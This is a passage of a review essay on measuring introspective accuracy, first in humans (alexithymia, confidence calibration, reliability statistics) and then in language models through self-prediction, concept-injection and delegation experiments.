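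The evidence on alexithymia and heartbeat perception is therefore messy. *Alexithymia and Alcohol Use* describes a meta-analysis that found no overall relationship between alexithymia and accuracy on behavioural tests, but 28 of its 32 accuracy studies used heartbeat counting. In the 2021 study of 182 people, those with more alexithymia counted their heartbeats more accurately but were worse at judging how accurate they were. Because it is easy to do well at heartbeat counting by guessing, neither result is much evidence of who can feel their heart. Even a perfect heartbeat test would miss a large part of the problem, since a person can feel her heart racing and still not know whether she is frightened or excited.

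### Telling emotions apart in daily life

Researchers can also look for signs of difficulty in what people report feeling at particular moments. *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment* (Hoemann, Barrett and Quigley, 2021) examines emotional granularity, the ability to create precise emotions that fit the situation. The word "create" reflects the theory that people construct emotions instead of detecting them. Participants in such studies rate their emotions several times a day for days or weeks, and researchers calculate how closely the ratings of similar emotions rise and fall together.

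Suppose Nadia rates her anger, sadness and fear at every prompt. If all three are high on bad days and low on good ones, she has low granularity, because her ratings only distinguish feeling bad from feeling fine. If she is angry but not sad after an argument, and sad but not angry after a funeral, her granularity is higher. Unlike the TAS-20, this method doesn't require her to say how well she understands her feelings, which is a big advantage.

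A granularity score doesn't show whether any of a person's emotion ratings were right. Someone who answered at random would seem to have high granularity, because their ratings would not rise and fall together. Someone who spent two weeks dealing with a divorce might really have felt angry, sad and afraid at once, and would get a low score for reporting this accurately.

Hoemann and colleagues also found that granularity rises as people keep reporting their emotions. People may be learning to make finer distinctions, as Hurlburt believes his participants do, or they may be learning to use the rating scales differently. In either case, a score from the first day is not equivalent to one from the fourteenth, so researchers would need to give everyone the same amount of practice before comparing their scores.

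### Poor access, few words or a different emotional life

A man who scores 75 on the TAS-20 may have distinct emotions that he fails to recognise. Of the possible explanations for his score, only this one would make him a poor introspector, and none of the measures above can separate it from the others.

A person with alexithymia may know what he feels but be unable to put it into words. Luminet and Nielson report that 15 of 16 studies found weaker language skills in people with alexithymia, at least in emotional contexts. The TAS-20 scores identifying and describing feelings separately to distinguish this problem from poor recognition, but the person answering has to know which problem he has. Some people who say they lack words for feelings use such words well on the awareness test, so a limited vocabulary can't be the full explanation.

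A man with alexithymia may have emotions that are less distinct than other people's. If people construct their emotions, a man with few emotional categories may have no hidden anger to discover. When he says "I just feel bad", he could be describing his experience accurately. On the older view that emotions exist whether or not anyone recognises them, the same words would be a failure of introspection. Psychologists can't score his report until they settle which view is right or find a measure of emotion that both sides accept.

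### Using alexithymia in a human baseline

Alexithymia research gives good reason to expect that a human baseline will include a substantial number of people who have difficulty identifying their own feelings. Clinicians saw these difficulties in patients before there were questionnaires, and about one adult in ten now reports enough of them to pass the usual cut-off. A baseline drawn only from healthy volunteers would probably include too few such people, because high scores are common among autistic people and psychosomatic patients. Whether they belong in the comparison group depends on what the comparison is for, and whether they are also worse at reporting their reasons or confidence is a separate question.

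The TAS-20 can't supply the scores for that baseline. A person who scores 40 has reported less difficulty than one who scores 70, but nobody has checked how often either of them is right about what they feel. Researchers could start by giving the scale to people who also do a task like Lee and colleagues' picture comparisons, which test whether someone's judgments about a single picture fit their earlier choices. If people with high TAS-20 scores contradicted themselves more often, that would be evidence that their reports of feelings are less reliable.

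## Is introspective accuracy one stable trait?

If introspective accuracy is a single trait, people who struggle to identify their feelings should also tend to be bad at judging whether their answers are correct and at explaining their choices. One distribution of human scores could then cover all three abilities. Researchers can test this only with scores that measure lasting differences between people, and many of the existing scores contain a lot of noise.

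### How much of the spread lasts?

Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that is stable rather than measurement noise. Split-half reliability estimates this from a single session, for example by correlating people's scores on the odd trials with their scores on the even trials. Retest reliability compares scores from different days, so day-to-day changes in people also lower it.

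Fleming and Dolan cited a split-half reliability of 0.69 from the 2010 experiment with striped patches. This was encouraging because earlier evidence for a stable ability to judge one's own memories was "surprisingly weak". Rahnev later estimated the split-half and test-retest reliability of 17 measures of metacognition. The table shows the average split-half reliability for all 17 and the test-retest reliability for the M-ratio, which corrects confidence scores for task performance.

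| Trials used | Split-half, average of 17 measures | Retest, M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

If both columns are right, a person's M-ratio is consistent within a day but often different the next. But the split-half figures may be too high. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.42 should, by the standard formula, raise the reliability to about 0.59, not 0.86. Guggenmos also found low split-half reliability for several of the same measures. If the true figures are lower, more of the change between days is noise.

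A person's M-ratio from one session poorly predicts how they would rank a week later. The retest figures come from only one data set, of 70 people tested on six days, but Rahnev notes that another group also found low values. If the daily fluctuations are independent, a researcher would need to average about six days of 400 trials each to reach a reliability of 0.8.

Guggenmos found that most people's M-ratios fell between 0 and 1.6. If the reliability is 0.42, removing the noise would shrink that range to about 0.3 to 1.3, which still leaves large differences between people. This estimate is rough because it applies the reliability from one data set to people from many others.

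Measures that don't correct for task performance were more reliable. The simplest, the gap between a person's average confidence when right and when wrong, had a retest reliability of 0.75 with 400 trials. However, people's skill at the task was also fairly stable, so part of that 0.75 may reflect skill rather than self-knowledge. Average confidence was the most stable measure, with a reliability above 0.86 even at 50 trials. People therefore differ reliably in how confident they are, but average confidence doesn't measure how accurate that confidence is.

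### What noise does to a score based on nine attributes

Noise is an even bigger problem for the attribute-weight studies. Morris and colleagues scored each person by correlating nine reported weights with nine fitted ones, and the average correlation for films was 0.57. Even if everyone's true accuracy were exactly 0.57, their scores would still vary, because each score is based on only nine pairs of weights.

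Correlations can't go above 1, so luck has less room to push a high score up than down. The Fisher transformation puts them on a scale where luck works about equally in both directions:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

A correlation of 0.57 becomes 0.65. On this scale, the typical error depends only on the number of pairs:

standard error = 1 / √(9 − 3) = 1 / √6 ≈ 0.41

About 95% of scores should fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, or between −0.15 and 1.45. Converted back into correlations, these limits are about −0.15 and 0.90.

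If all 235 people in the film study were equally accurate introspectors, chance alone would still give about 13 of them a score below zero and about 32 a score above 0.8. A histogram of the scores would seem to show a few very poor introspectors and a larger group of excellent ones. The calculation is approximate because it treats the nine attributes as a random sample from a bell-shaped distribution and leaves out errors in the fitted weights.

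Some of the spread may still reflect real differences between people. To estimate how much, a researcher can transform everyone's scores, calculate their variance and subtract the 1/6 expected from noise. If the variance were 0.30, about 0.13 would remain, giving a reliability of about 0.44. Anyone who publishes a histogram of individual accuracy should also report this reliability or show the spread expected from noise alone.

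A repeat test is better still. Cash and Oppenheimer ran one on a similar task in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (2024). People chose between three hypothetical homes 14 times, then reported how much weight they had given to each of six attributes. A day or two later, 239 of them repeated the task. Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that the accuracy scores have retest reliability, which is some evidence that people really differ in how well they know their weights.

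But a score can be stable for reasons other than stable insight. Someone who cares only about price will find her weights easier to report on both days than someone who considers six attributes. People may also remember what they said the day before. Cash and Oppenheimer kept the gap between sessions short because less consistent participants are more likely to drop out of long studies, which makes the remaining group look more reliable than it should.

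### Why a solid finding can rank people badly

It may seem odd that experiments can show convincingly that people have some insight and yet fail to show who has the most. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain that the two goals conflict. Their formula for retest reliability is

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

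The variance between sessions covers changes that affect everyone, such as practice. Suppose this variance is zero and two tests both have an error variance of 25. On the first test, people's true scores have a variance of 100, so its reliability is 100/125, or 0.8. On the second, they have a variance of 6.25, so its reliability is 6.25/31.25, or 0.2. The tests are equally noisy, but the second is less reliable because people's true scores differ less. For the same reason, it is better for measuring the group average.

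Experimental psychologists usually study averages, so they tend to keep tasks on which everyone behaves alike. For instance, people shown a large letter made of small ones identify the large letter faster than the small ones. Hedge and colleagues found this effect in two sessions three weeks apart, and nearly everyone showed it. But the retest reliability of its size was zero, meaning that the size of a person's effect in one session did not predict its size in the other. The same participants filled in an impulsivity questionnaire whose scales had reliabilities of 0.78 to 0.91, so they were not unusually changeable.

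The finding that people know their own weights better than observers do is also about averages. It would hold even if everyone had the same modest advantage, in which case people would not differ in how well they introspect.

Subtracting one score from another often gives a less reliable measure, because it removes much of what differs between people and leaves the noise. In one of the studies by Hedge and colleagues, people's response times on two versions of a task had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between them had a reliability of only 0.40. The M-ratio divides instead of subtracting, but it also removes a stable difference between people, their skill at the task. This may partly explain why it is less reliable than the uncorrected measures.

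### From one confidence task to another

Despite the noise, researchers have found that people who judge their answers well on one task tend to do so on others. The most striking result comes from *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* (Song, Kanai and colleagues, 2011). Eighteen people did 540 trials on each of two visual tasks. The odd patch differed in contrast in one task, much like the 2010 experiment, and in tilt in the other. How well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones correlated at 0.71 across the tasks, while their visual skill showed almost no correlation (0.05).

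With 18 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.88. The tasks also differed mainly in the feature that made one patch stand out, a limitation that Song and colleagues acknowledge.

In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) gave 181 young adults more varied tasks. The title refers to g, the general factor that some psychologists believe underlies all kinds of intelligence. Participants remembered word pairs, answered general knowledge questions, judged which of two circles held more dots, and did a mental task with letters and numbers. They rated their confidence after every answer.

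When the researchers calculated an M-ratio for each person on each task, the correlations between tasks were only 0.05 to 0.25. They also fitted everyone's data with a single statistical model that allows for the noise in each person's score, and this gave correlations of 0.28 to 0.69. All but the lowest, between word memory and dots, were clearly above zero.

Can such different figures both be right? Noise weakens correlations, and Charles Spearman's formula, which Hedge and colleagues also use, estimates by how much:

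true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

The correlation between general knowledge and dots was 0.21 using individual scores and 0.69 in the model. Correcting the first figure for unreliability gives roughly the second if each score had a reliability of about 0.3. That reliability is plausible for scores based on 40 trials, given that Rahnev found 0.16 to 0.42 with 50. But the correction magnifies any error in the original figure, and the model's range for this correlation was 0.36 to 0.94.

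Another reason for caution is that Mazancieux and colleagues changed their planned analysis after collecting the data, though they say so openly and give sensible reasons. *Multidomain Metacognitive Task Assessment* reanalysed the data and also found missing confidence ratings and many scores close to the maximum, which make it harder to tell people apart.

Later studies also suggest a modest overlap. In *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered study of vision, memory for past events, and knowledge of nutrition and economics. At most 15–20% of the variation in metacognition was shared across these areas, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.4. Controlling for cognitive ability did not remove the overlap. The correlation was lowest between the two knowledge tasks, although they were equally hard and looked much the same. Lund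 and colleagues suggest this may be because people start with different beliefs about how much they know about each subject.

*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* covers 10 tasks and between 253 and 547 adults in Denmark and Poland. A weak general metacognitive ability, plus more specific abilities for perceptual and cognitive tasks, best described the data. This fits a review, described by Mazancieux and colleagues, that found a clear correlation between perceptual tasks but uncertain evidence for one between perception and memory.

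The overlap varies a lot between pairs of tasks. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* reports a correlation of 0.09 between M-ratios on two tasks, among 473 people. In *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, the correlation was 0.37 between a memory task and a learning task. In *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, it was 0.58 between two tasks with no right answers: choosing between sooner and later rewards, and deciding whether to take a lottery. These studies used different measures, so the figures are not strictly comparable. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* reports that task format also affects the overlap between vision and memory, where earlier results had conflicted.

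Even a real general ability might not be introspection. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that it could be skill at judging how hard a question is. Most people can tell that a famous actor is easier to name than an obscure one, and that two circles with similar numbers of dots are hard to compare. An observer could judge this just as well. Scores could also reflect effort, since someone who rates her confidence carelessly will score poorly on every task.

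Average confidence is more consistent across tasks than introspective accuracy. In the study of 473 people, overall confidence correlated at 0.52 between the two tasks, while the M-ratio, a measure of introspective accuracy, correlated at only 0.09. Part of the gap may arise because the confidence measure is less noisy.

### Patients who seem impaired in only one area

If one ability produced all confidence judgments, damage to it should affect them on every task. *Metacognitive Deficiency in a Perceptual but Not a Memory Task* (Sadeghi, Ekhtiari and colleagues, 2017) compared 23 men on methadone treatment for opiate dependence with 24 healthy men. On a visual task, the patients' average M-ratio was 0.67 and the healthy men's was 1.01. On a word memory task, the averages were 0.82 and 0.93, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

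The statistics don't establish that the damage was limited to one kind of self-monitoring, although it looks that way. Showing that the patients' problem was specific to vision would require a reliably larger gap between the groups for vision than for memory, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.20, or 0.08 with another way of scoring memory). The patients may have had a smaller problem with memory that a study of 47 people couldn't detect.

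M-ratios on the vision and memory tasks had a correlation of only 0.12 across both groups, which could mean that the tasks measure separate abilities. But people's scores also did not correlate significantly between two halves of the memory task, one with words that were easy to picture and one with words that were not. Few would conclude that judging one's memory for "table" and judging it for "justice" are unrelated abilities. Sadeghi and colleagues accept that noise could explain this result, since each score used only 100 trials. Noise could also explain the low correlation between vision and memory.

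Brain injuries also provide evidence for separate abilities. Mazancieux and colleagues cite a study in which damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex made people worse at judging their visual answers but not their memories. Their own results suggest that tasks share some processes, while other processes are specific to each task.

### Feelings, confidence and reasons in the same people

All of these studies compare one set of confidence ratings with another. Very few studies have examined whether people who judge their answers well also know their feelings or their reasons. No published study appears to have measured all three in the same people.

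Lee and colleagues came closest for feelings. Their participants judged whether each picture stirred more or less positive emotion than the middle of the set, rated their confidence in each answer, and separately filled in an alexithymia questionnaire. They expected people with high alexithymia scores to do worse at judging the pictures, but those scores did not correlate significantly with any of their measures. With only 32 people, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of about 0.3. The picture task showed some retest reliability, including for the M-ratio, so its scores were probably not pure noise.

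Introspection questionnaires failed to predict how well people knew the weights behind their choices, but this is little evidence about whether accuracy about one's reasons is a stable trait, because the questionnaires measure what people think of their own insight. Cash and Oppenheimer got similar results when they ran their task in four areas of choice. This suggests that the method works beyond choices about homes, but similar group results don't show that the same individuals did well each time.

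A proper test would need many people. Suppose skill at judging one's answers and knowledge of one's weights have a true correlation of 0.4, and their scores have reliabilities of 0.42 and 0.5. By Spearman's formula, the expected observed correlation would be only about 0.18, and a researcher would need about 230 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true correlation were 0.2, she would need more than 900.

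### One distribution or several?

For now, the evidence supports using several distributions to describe human introspective accuracy, not one. The accuracy of people's confidence judgments correlates across tasks enough to suggest a general component, but not enough for one task to stand in for another. If the true correlation between two tasks is 0.4, a person at the 90th percentile on one should be at about the 70th on the other, and has a nearly 30% chance of being below average on it. Perceptual and cognitive tasks therefore need separate distributions, and results from the two knowledge tasks in the study by Lund and colleagues suggest that even similar-looking topics may differ.

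Knowledge of reasons and knowledge of feelings also need their own distributions, though the case for this is weaker. Nobody has shown whether they are separate abilities or go together, so combining them into one score would assume that they go together. If large studies later find strong correlations, researchers can easily merge the distributions, but they couldn't split a combined score.

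## What do AI introspection tests measure, and against what standard?

Most research on people measures how well they introspect and how much they differ, while most research on language models still tests whether they introspect at all. The language model tests therefore compare a model with whatever could produce the same answers without introspection, such as guessing, a tendency to say yes, or a second model trained on the first one's behaviour, and very few compare models with people.

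### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024) set an early pattern for these tests. It fine-tuned a model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of its output, and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. As *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, the first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it had privileged access.

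This is an observer control, like the one Morris and colleagues used for people's choices, except that the observer is another model. Any score above the observer's counts as good, even if both are low.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model might predict itself better than a differently trained model does, even without introspection. Its guesses about what any model would say may come from the same habits as its actual answers, which the other model doesn't fully share.

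The advantage doesn't always appear. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Training helped a lot, but each model learned to judge the other's behaviour as well as the other judged its own. Without that comparison, the improvement would have looked like growing self-knowledge.

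Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without any special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, which models must do without reasoning step by step first:

- predicting a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of their own response
- predicting what they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- working out which of five versions of a question led to a given response
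- writing clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of themselves to guess

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). But the other models were not close copies, so the objection about similarity applies here too. The clue task also provides little evidence, because nearly every model scored above 90%.

Naphade and colleagues' most striking result comes from OpenAI's GPT 5.2. When they asked it to predict what it would decide after reasoning, its predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. They conclude that models have hidden access to their later decisions. However, this comparison had no outside observer, and their analysis of a smaller model suggests that asking for a prediction may simply have improved the answer. The request made the smaller model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma,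 which they think may have led to a more careful analysis.

### A near twin and a cheap outsider

Song, Mahowald and Hu dealt with the similarity problem by comparing models with near twins. They tested 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. A language model gives every sentence a probability, so the researchers could measure its preference directly:

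ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and calculated a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its two possible answers. The test of introspection is whether model A's ΔMeta matches A's own ΔDirect more closely than it matches the ΔDirect of a very similar model B. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers that started their training. Correct grammar judgments don't count as introspection here, because a model can identify the correct sentence without accessing its own probabilities.

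The models did well on grammar by both methods, but their two sets of preferences agreed only weakly (about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). After adjusting for similarity between models, the researchers found no sign that a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's.

If model B's probabilities are almost the same as model A's, A could outperform B only narrowly, even with perfect introspection. The study partly addressed this problem by comparing models with a wide range of similarity and by analysing only the 294 sentence pairs on which at least some models disagreed.

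*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of observer in response to an earlier study. In that study, Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence and then say whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection if the internal state had caused the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues object that, by this standard, a person would also be introspecting if she woke up, read a thermometer that someone had used on her while she slept, and reported that she had a fever.

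Under their definition, a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states through a process that is more reliable than any process a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The model isn't introspecting if anyone can read its sentence and guess the temperature just as well, but it might be if an outsider would need a long, computationally intensive analysis of its activations.

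Developers can record every activation in a model, so in principle they can learn anything the model could report about itself. If introspection required information that outsiders could not get at all, no model could count as introspecting. A definition should therefore consider how much effort it takes outsiders to get the information.

The four models tested, from OpenAI and Google, nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperatures no better than chance, and no better than other models reading the same sentences. This is good evidence against introspection about temperature, but weak evidence about other states. Temperature takes effect only after a model has calculated its scores for the next word, so the model may have had nothing internal to detect.

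### Injecting a concept

Researchers can avoid guessing what is inside a model by putting a concept there themselves, a method called concept injection. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used it to test the company's Claude models. The researcher records a model's activations as it reads "Tell me about bread" and subtracts its average activations for other words. The remaining pattern represents bread. The researcher then tells the model that someone may inject thoughts, adds the pattern to its activations during an unrelated conversation, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and what that thought is about.

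Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the internal state causes the description, so a different state would have led to a different one.
- Internality: the model doesn't work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers that it is in the state, instead of just turning the state into words. Injecting "love" might make a model say "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the likeliest next word.

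To pass a trial, the model had to give a coherent answer, report detecting something before the concept word appeared in its text, and name the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, passed about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. The standard versions of the models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, though that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

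The 20% success rate is far above chance, since a model would have to say yes and then guess the right word. It is also a best case, and Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, two of 50 responses suggested introspection. The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it.

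### Noticing without identifying

Reporting that a concept was injected and naming that concept may be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. With injection at the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of usable trials and Llama in 32%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer.

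"Apple" made up 75% of the specific wrong concepts Qwen named, and it was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete, pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the content, we might expect near misses instead, such as "sea" for "ocean".

Two further experiments support the separation between detecting an injection and naming the concept. When the researchers made the model say the concept word before asking the question, it became much better at naming the concept but only somewhat better at detecting the injection. When they stopped injecting before Qwen began its answer, its detection rate barely changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect that something is unusual and then guess the concept by other means. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain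 their choices.

Their controls also show that a low false-alarm rate on untouched trials isn't enough, because the injection can make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. At one setting, Qwen answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes to the real question more often than to either of these. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, so its reports there are poor evidence of introspection.

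### Could the text explain the score?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the most detailed case against these tests. It examines two designs and argues that models can pass both by responding to their input.

One design is based on biofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own heart rate or brain activity. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations as it read short sentences describing actions, some of them unethical. They trained a classifier on these activations and used its output to give each sentence one of two labels. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It did well, which they interpreted as the model monitoring its own activations.

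But the model could have used the fact that one label went with unethical actions. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by randomly shuffling the ethical labels before training the classifier. The new labels still depended on the model's activations but no longer matched anything meaningful in the sentences. The model's accuracy dropped close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

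In another version of the test, the labels came from the main patterns of variation in the activations rather than ethical judgments. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's starting representation of the words, before any layer had processed them. These classifiers generally predicted the labels about as well as the model did.

They found the same in a related test, in which a model predicts how strongly it favours a fact it has learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over contrary evidence in the prompt. The classifier was given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It still got 57% of the labels right for Google's Gemma 3 27B, which itself got 48%, and 50% for Llama 3 70B, which got 46%.

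Singh and colleagues express their requirement in terms of information. If t is the text, h(t) the model's hidden states (its activations) and y the correct label, a fair test needs

I(t; y) to be low and I(h(t); y) to be high

where I measures how much knowing one thing reveals about the other. Taken strictly, no test of this kind could pass. A model with fixed weights always produces the same activations from the same text, so anyone with a copy of the model could calculate the labels from the text. The condition makes more sense if "low" means that a simple method can't extract the label, which brings back the idea of computational cost.

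The shuffled labels may also be too hard a test, because they follow an arbitrary direction in the model's activations. A system might have considerable access to its meaningful states and still be unable to report on an arbitrary direction. The result shows that the original success is poor evidence of introspection, but models may still be capable of it.

The other design, Lindsey's, tests whether a model can detect a concept injected into its activations. A model that does so might only be detecting that something is odd. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone and put instructions such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B had shown the pattern Lindsey found in Claude, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But both models also reported an injected thought in many of the trials where only the prompt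 had changed.

That alone proves little, because the only options were "injected thought" and "nothing", and something clearly had happened. The more important test added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama's answers were then close to chance, and most were "injected thought". Gemma's were mostly "nothing". Neither model could reliably distinguish a change to its activations from a change to its prompt.

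Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders can't alter their activations. In a separate experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while Claude read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the injected "thought" when asked, and could still copy the sentence correctly. This is some evidence that Claude models can distinguish an injected concept from the text they are reading, although copying a sentence is easier than deciding which of two sources something unusual came from.

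### Why privileged access may not be enough

Singh and colleagues also argue that even a model with privileged access might not be introspecting. Everything a language model does depends on its hidden states. When a model labels a film review as positive, it uses its internal representation of the review, but nobody calls this introspection. A task doesn't become introspective just because the researchers calculated the correct answers from hidden states that an observer couldn't see.

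Singh and colleagues reserve the word for a second-order process, meaning a computation whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. The second-order process should be separable from the first-order one, perhaps using different components, and should fail in different ways. A model gives a wrong answer if the first-order process fails, but a right answer with badly judged confidence if only the second-order process fails. Behaviour alone can't establish this separation, so they also want evidence from inside the model.

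This is a much stronger requirement than beating an observer. They accept that, on other philosophical views, people infer their own mental states in the same way as they infer other people's, but they consider this weaker kind of self-knowledge comparatively easy to achieve.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly isn't an alternative to introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, a model has introspected if someone changes its internal state and its report depends on that change by an internal route and doesn't merely put the change into words. The disagreement is partly about how to define introspection.

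They also designed a task to avoid some of the earlier problems. A model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Only the first piece of its answer counts, so it can't read its own text for clues. Three fairly small models located 44–66% of injections on average, while guessing among the positions would locate 10%. Putting the word for the concept in the list, without an injection, did not produce the same reports. This answers part of the objection, though an ordinary word in a list is much less odd than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

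These scores come from favourable conditions, since the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The averages also hide some poor results. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, the Llama model located 36% of the injections but also reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produce the reports, focusing on attention heads, small components that carry information from one place in the text to another. A group of heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position it reports. When the researchers combined activity from two runs with injections at different positions, the model usually reported the position from the run that supplied the later heads' activity. Resetting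 the middle-layer heads suppressed the report even when the later heads still carried the location.

In a mechanistic study discussed by Singh and colleagues, Macar and colleagues found a network of components in Gemma 3 27B that detects anomalies. Adding a learned pattern to the model's activations raised its detection reports by about 75% for new concepts, while leaving most of the underlying computation unchanged. Much of the score therefore depends on how readily the model answers yes. Researchers who study human confidence face a similar problem and deal with it by separating bias from sensitivity.

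*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that components that detect artificial injections can also report a model's natural states. The study trained models to report simple internal signals that nobody had injected, and found that the components responsible for detecting anomalies were also involved in these reports. The results don't settle whether models have privileged access without such training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

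### How much the set-up matters

Other recent studies of open-weight models have produced very different scores. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight models with up to 15 billion weights and found no introspection. Ferrara altered a model's activations while it worked on an ordinary benchmark question, then asked whether anything had changed. The comparisons included sham runs with no alteration, random disturbances, and an observer that saw only the model's visible output.

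Ferrara scored the reports by the area under the ROC curve, a measure also used for human confidence, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, the models scored 0.5007. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes scored almost 1, so the test could detect the ability when it was there. Simple classifiers could also tell from the activations of two models whether a run had been altered, with 75% and 96% accuracy, so those models contained the information even though their answers did not reflect it.

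Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer to the yes-or-no question every time, so its answers alone could not distinguish altered runs from sham runs. But its stated confidence in that answer was lower in the runs Ferrara had altered, and separated them from sham runs with a score of 0.647.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) had more success with small models in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They found that injections pushed small models towards saying yes, so they used tasks where a general bias towards yes wouldn't help. Models with 2–3 billion weights or more reliably beat chance, but models with 1 billion did not.

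Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show how much test conditions can affect results. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a pattern into one of them, and asked which sentence had changed. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The finished base model was right 90% of the time when the pattern was injected at the first layer, but only 38% of the time at the seventh. Ferrara's null result may therefore reflect the places and strengths tested, and Ferrara limits the claim to those conditions. Likewise, high scores from studies that search for the best settings are best-case results.

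Rubin and colleagues also question how impressive a high score is. Early in OLMo's training, a simple classifier could read the location of the injection from the model's activations with 98% accuracy, while the model's own answers were still no better than guesses. Even before training, when the weights were random, the classifier was right 37% of the time. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find. A model's report of that trace does tell us something about its internal activity, but it gives little reason to expect the model to describe its reasoning accurately.

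### Games that reward self-knowledge

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts methods from research on animals to avoid relying on self-reports. In its Delegate Game, a model can answer a difficult question itself or pass it to a teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. A model that can predict which questions it is likely to get wrong should delegate them.

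Ackerman measured the correlation between a model's earlier success on each question and its decision whether to answer, after controlling for surface clues such as the question's topic and length. Perfect performance would score 1, and the highest score among 17 models was about 0.3. This measure is harsh because a model could follow its confidence perfectly and still score badly if that confidence was often wrong. A fairer version compares the decisions with how evenly the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers, and the best model reached almost 0.5.

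Together, the surface clues and the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer often predicted its decisions at least as well as its own record did. Psychologists suspect that people also judge how confident they are partly from cues like these.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell what it would say. The model sees a question that it answered earlier, but not its answer. The prompt states that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. Because models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, Ackerman also used a neutral prompt, which states that the earlier response was lost. The score is

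lift = (change rate − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 30% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 65% after learning that it was wrong, its lift is 0.35/0.70, or 0.5. A model that could always identify its earlier answer would score 1. The best models scored about 0.5. Only three models, all from OpenAI, improved on both sets of questions in a way that Ackerman couldn't explain by simpler strategies, such as choosing at random or picking an implausible option.

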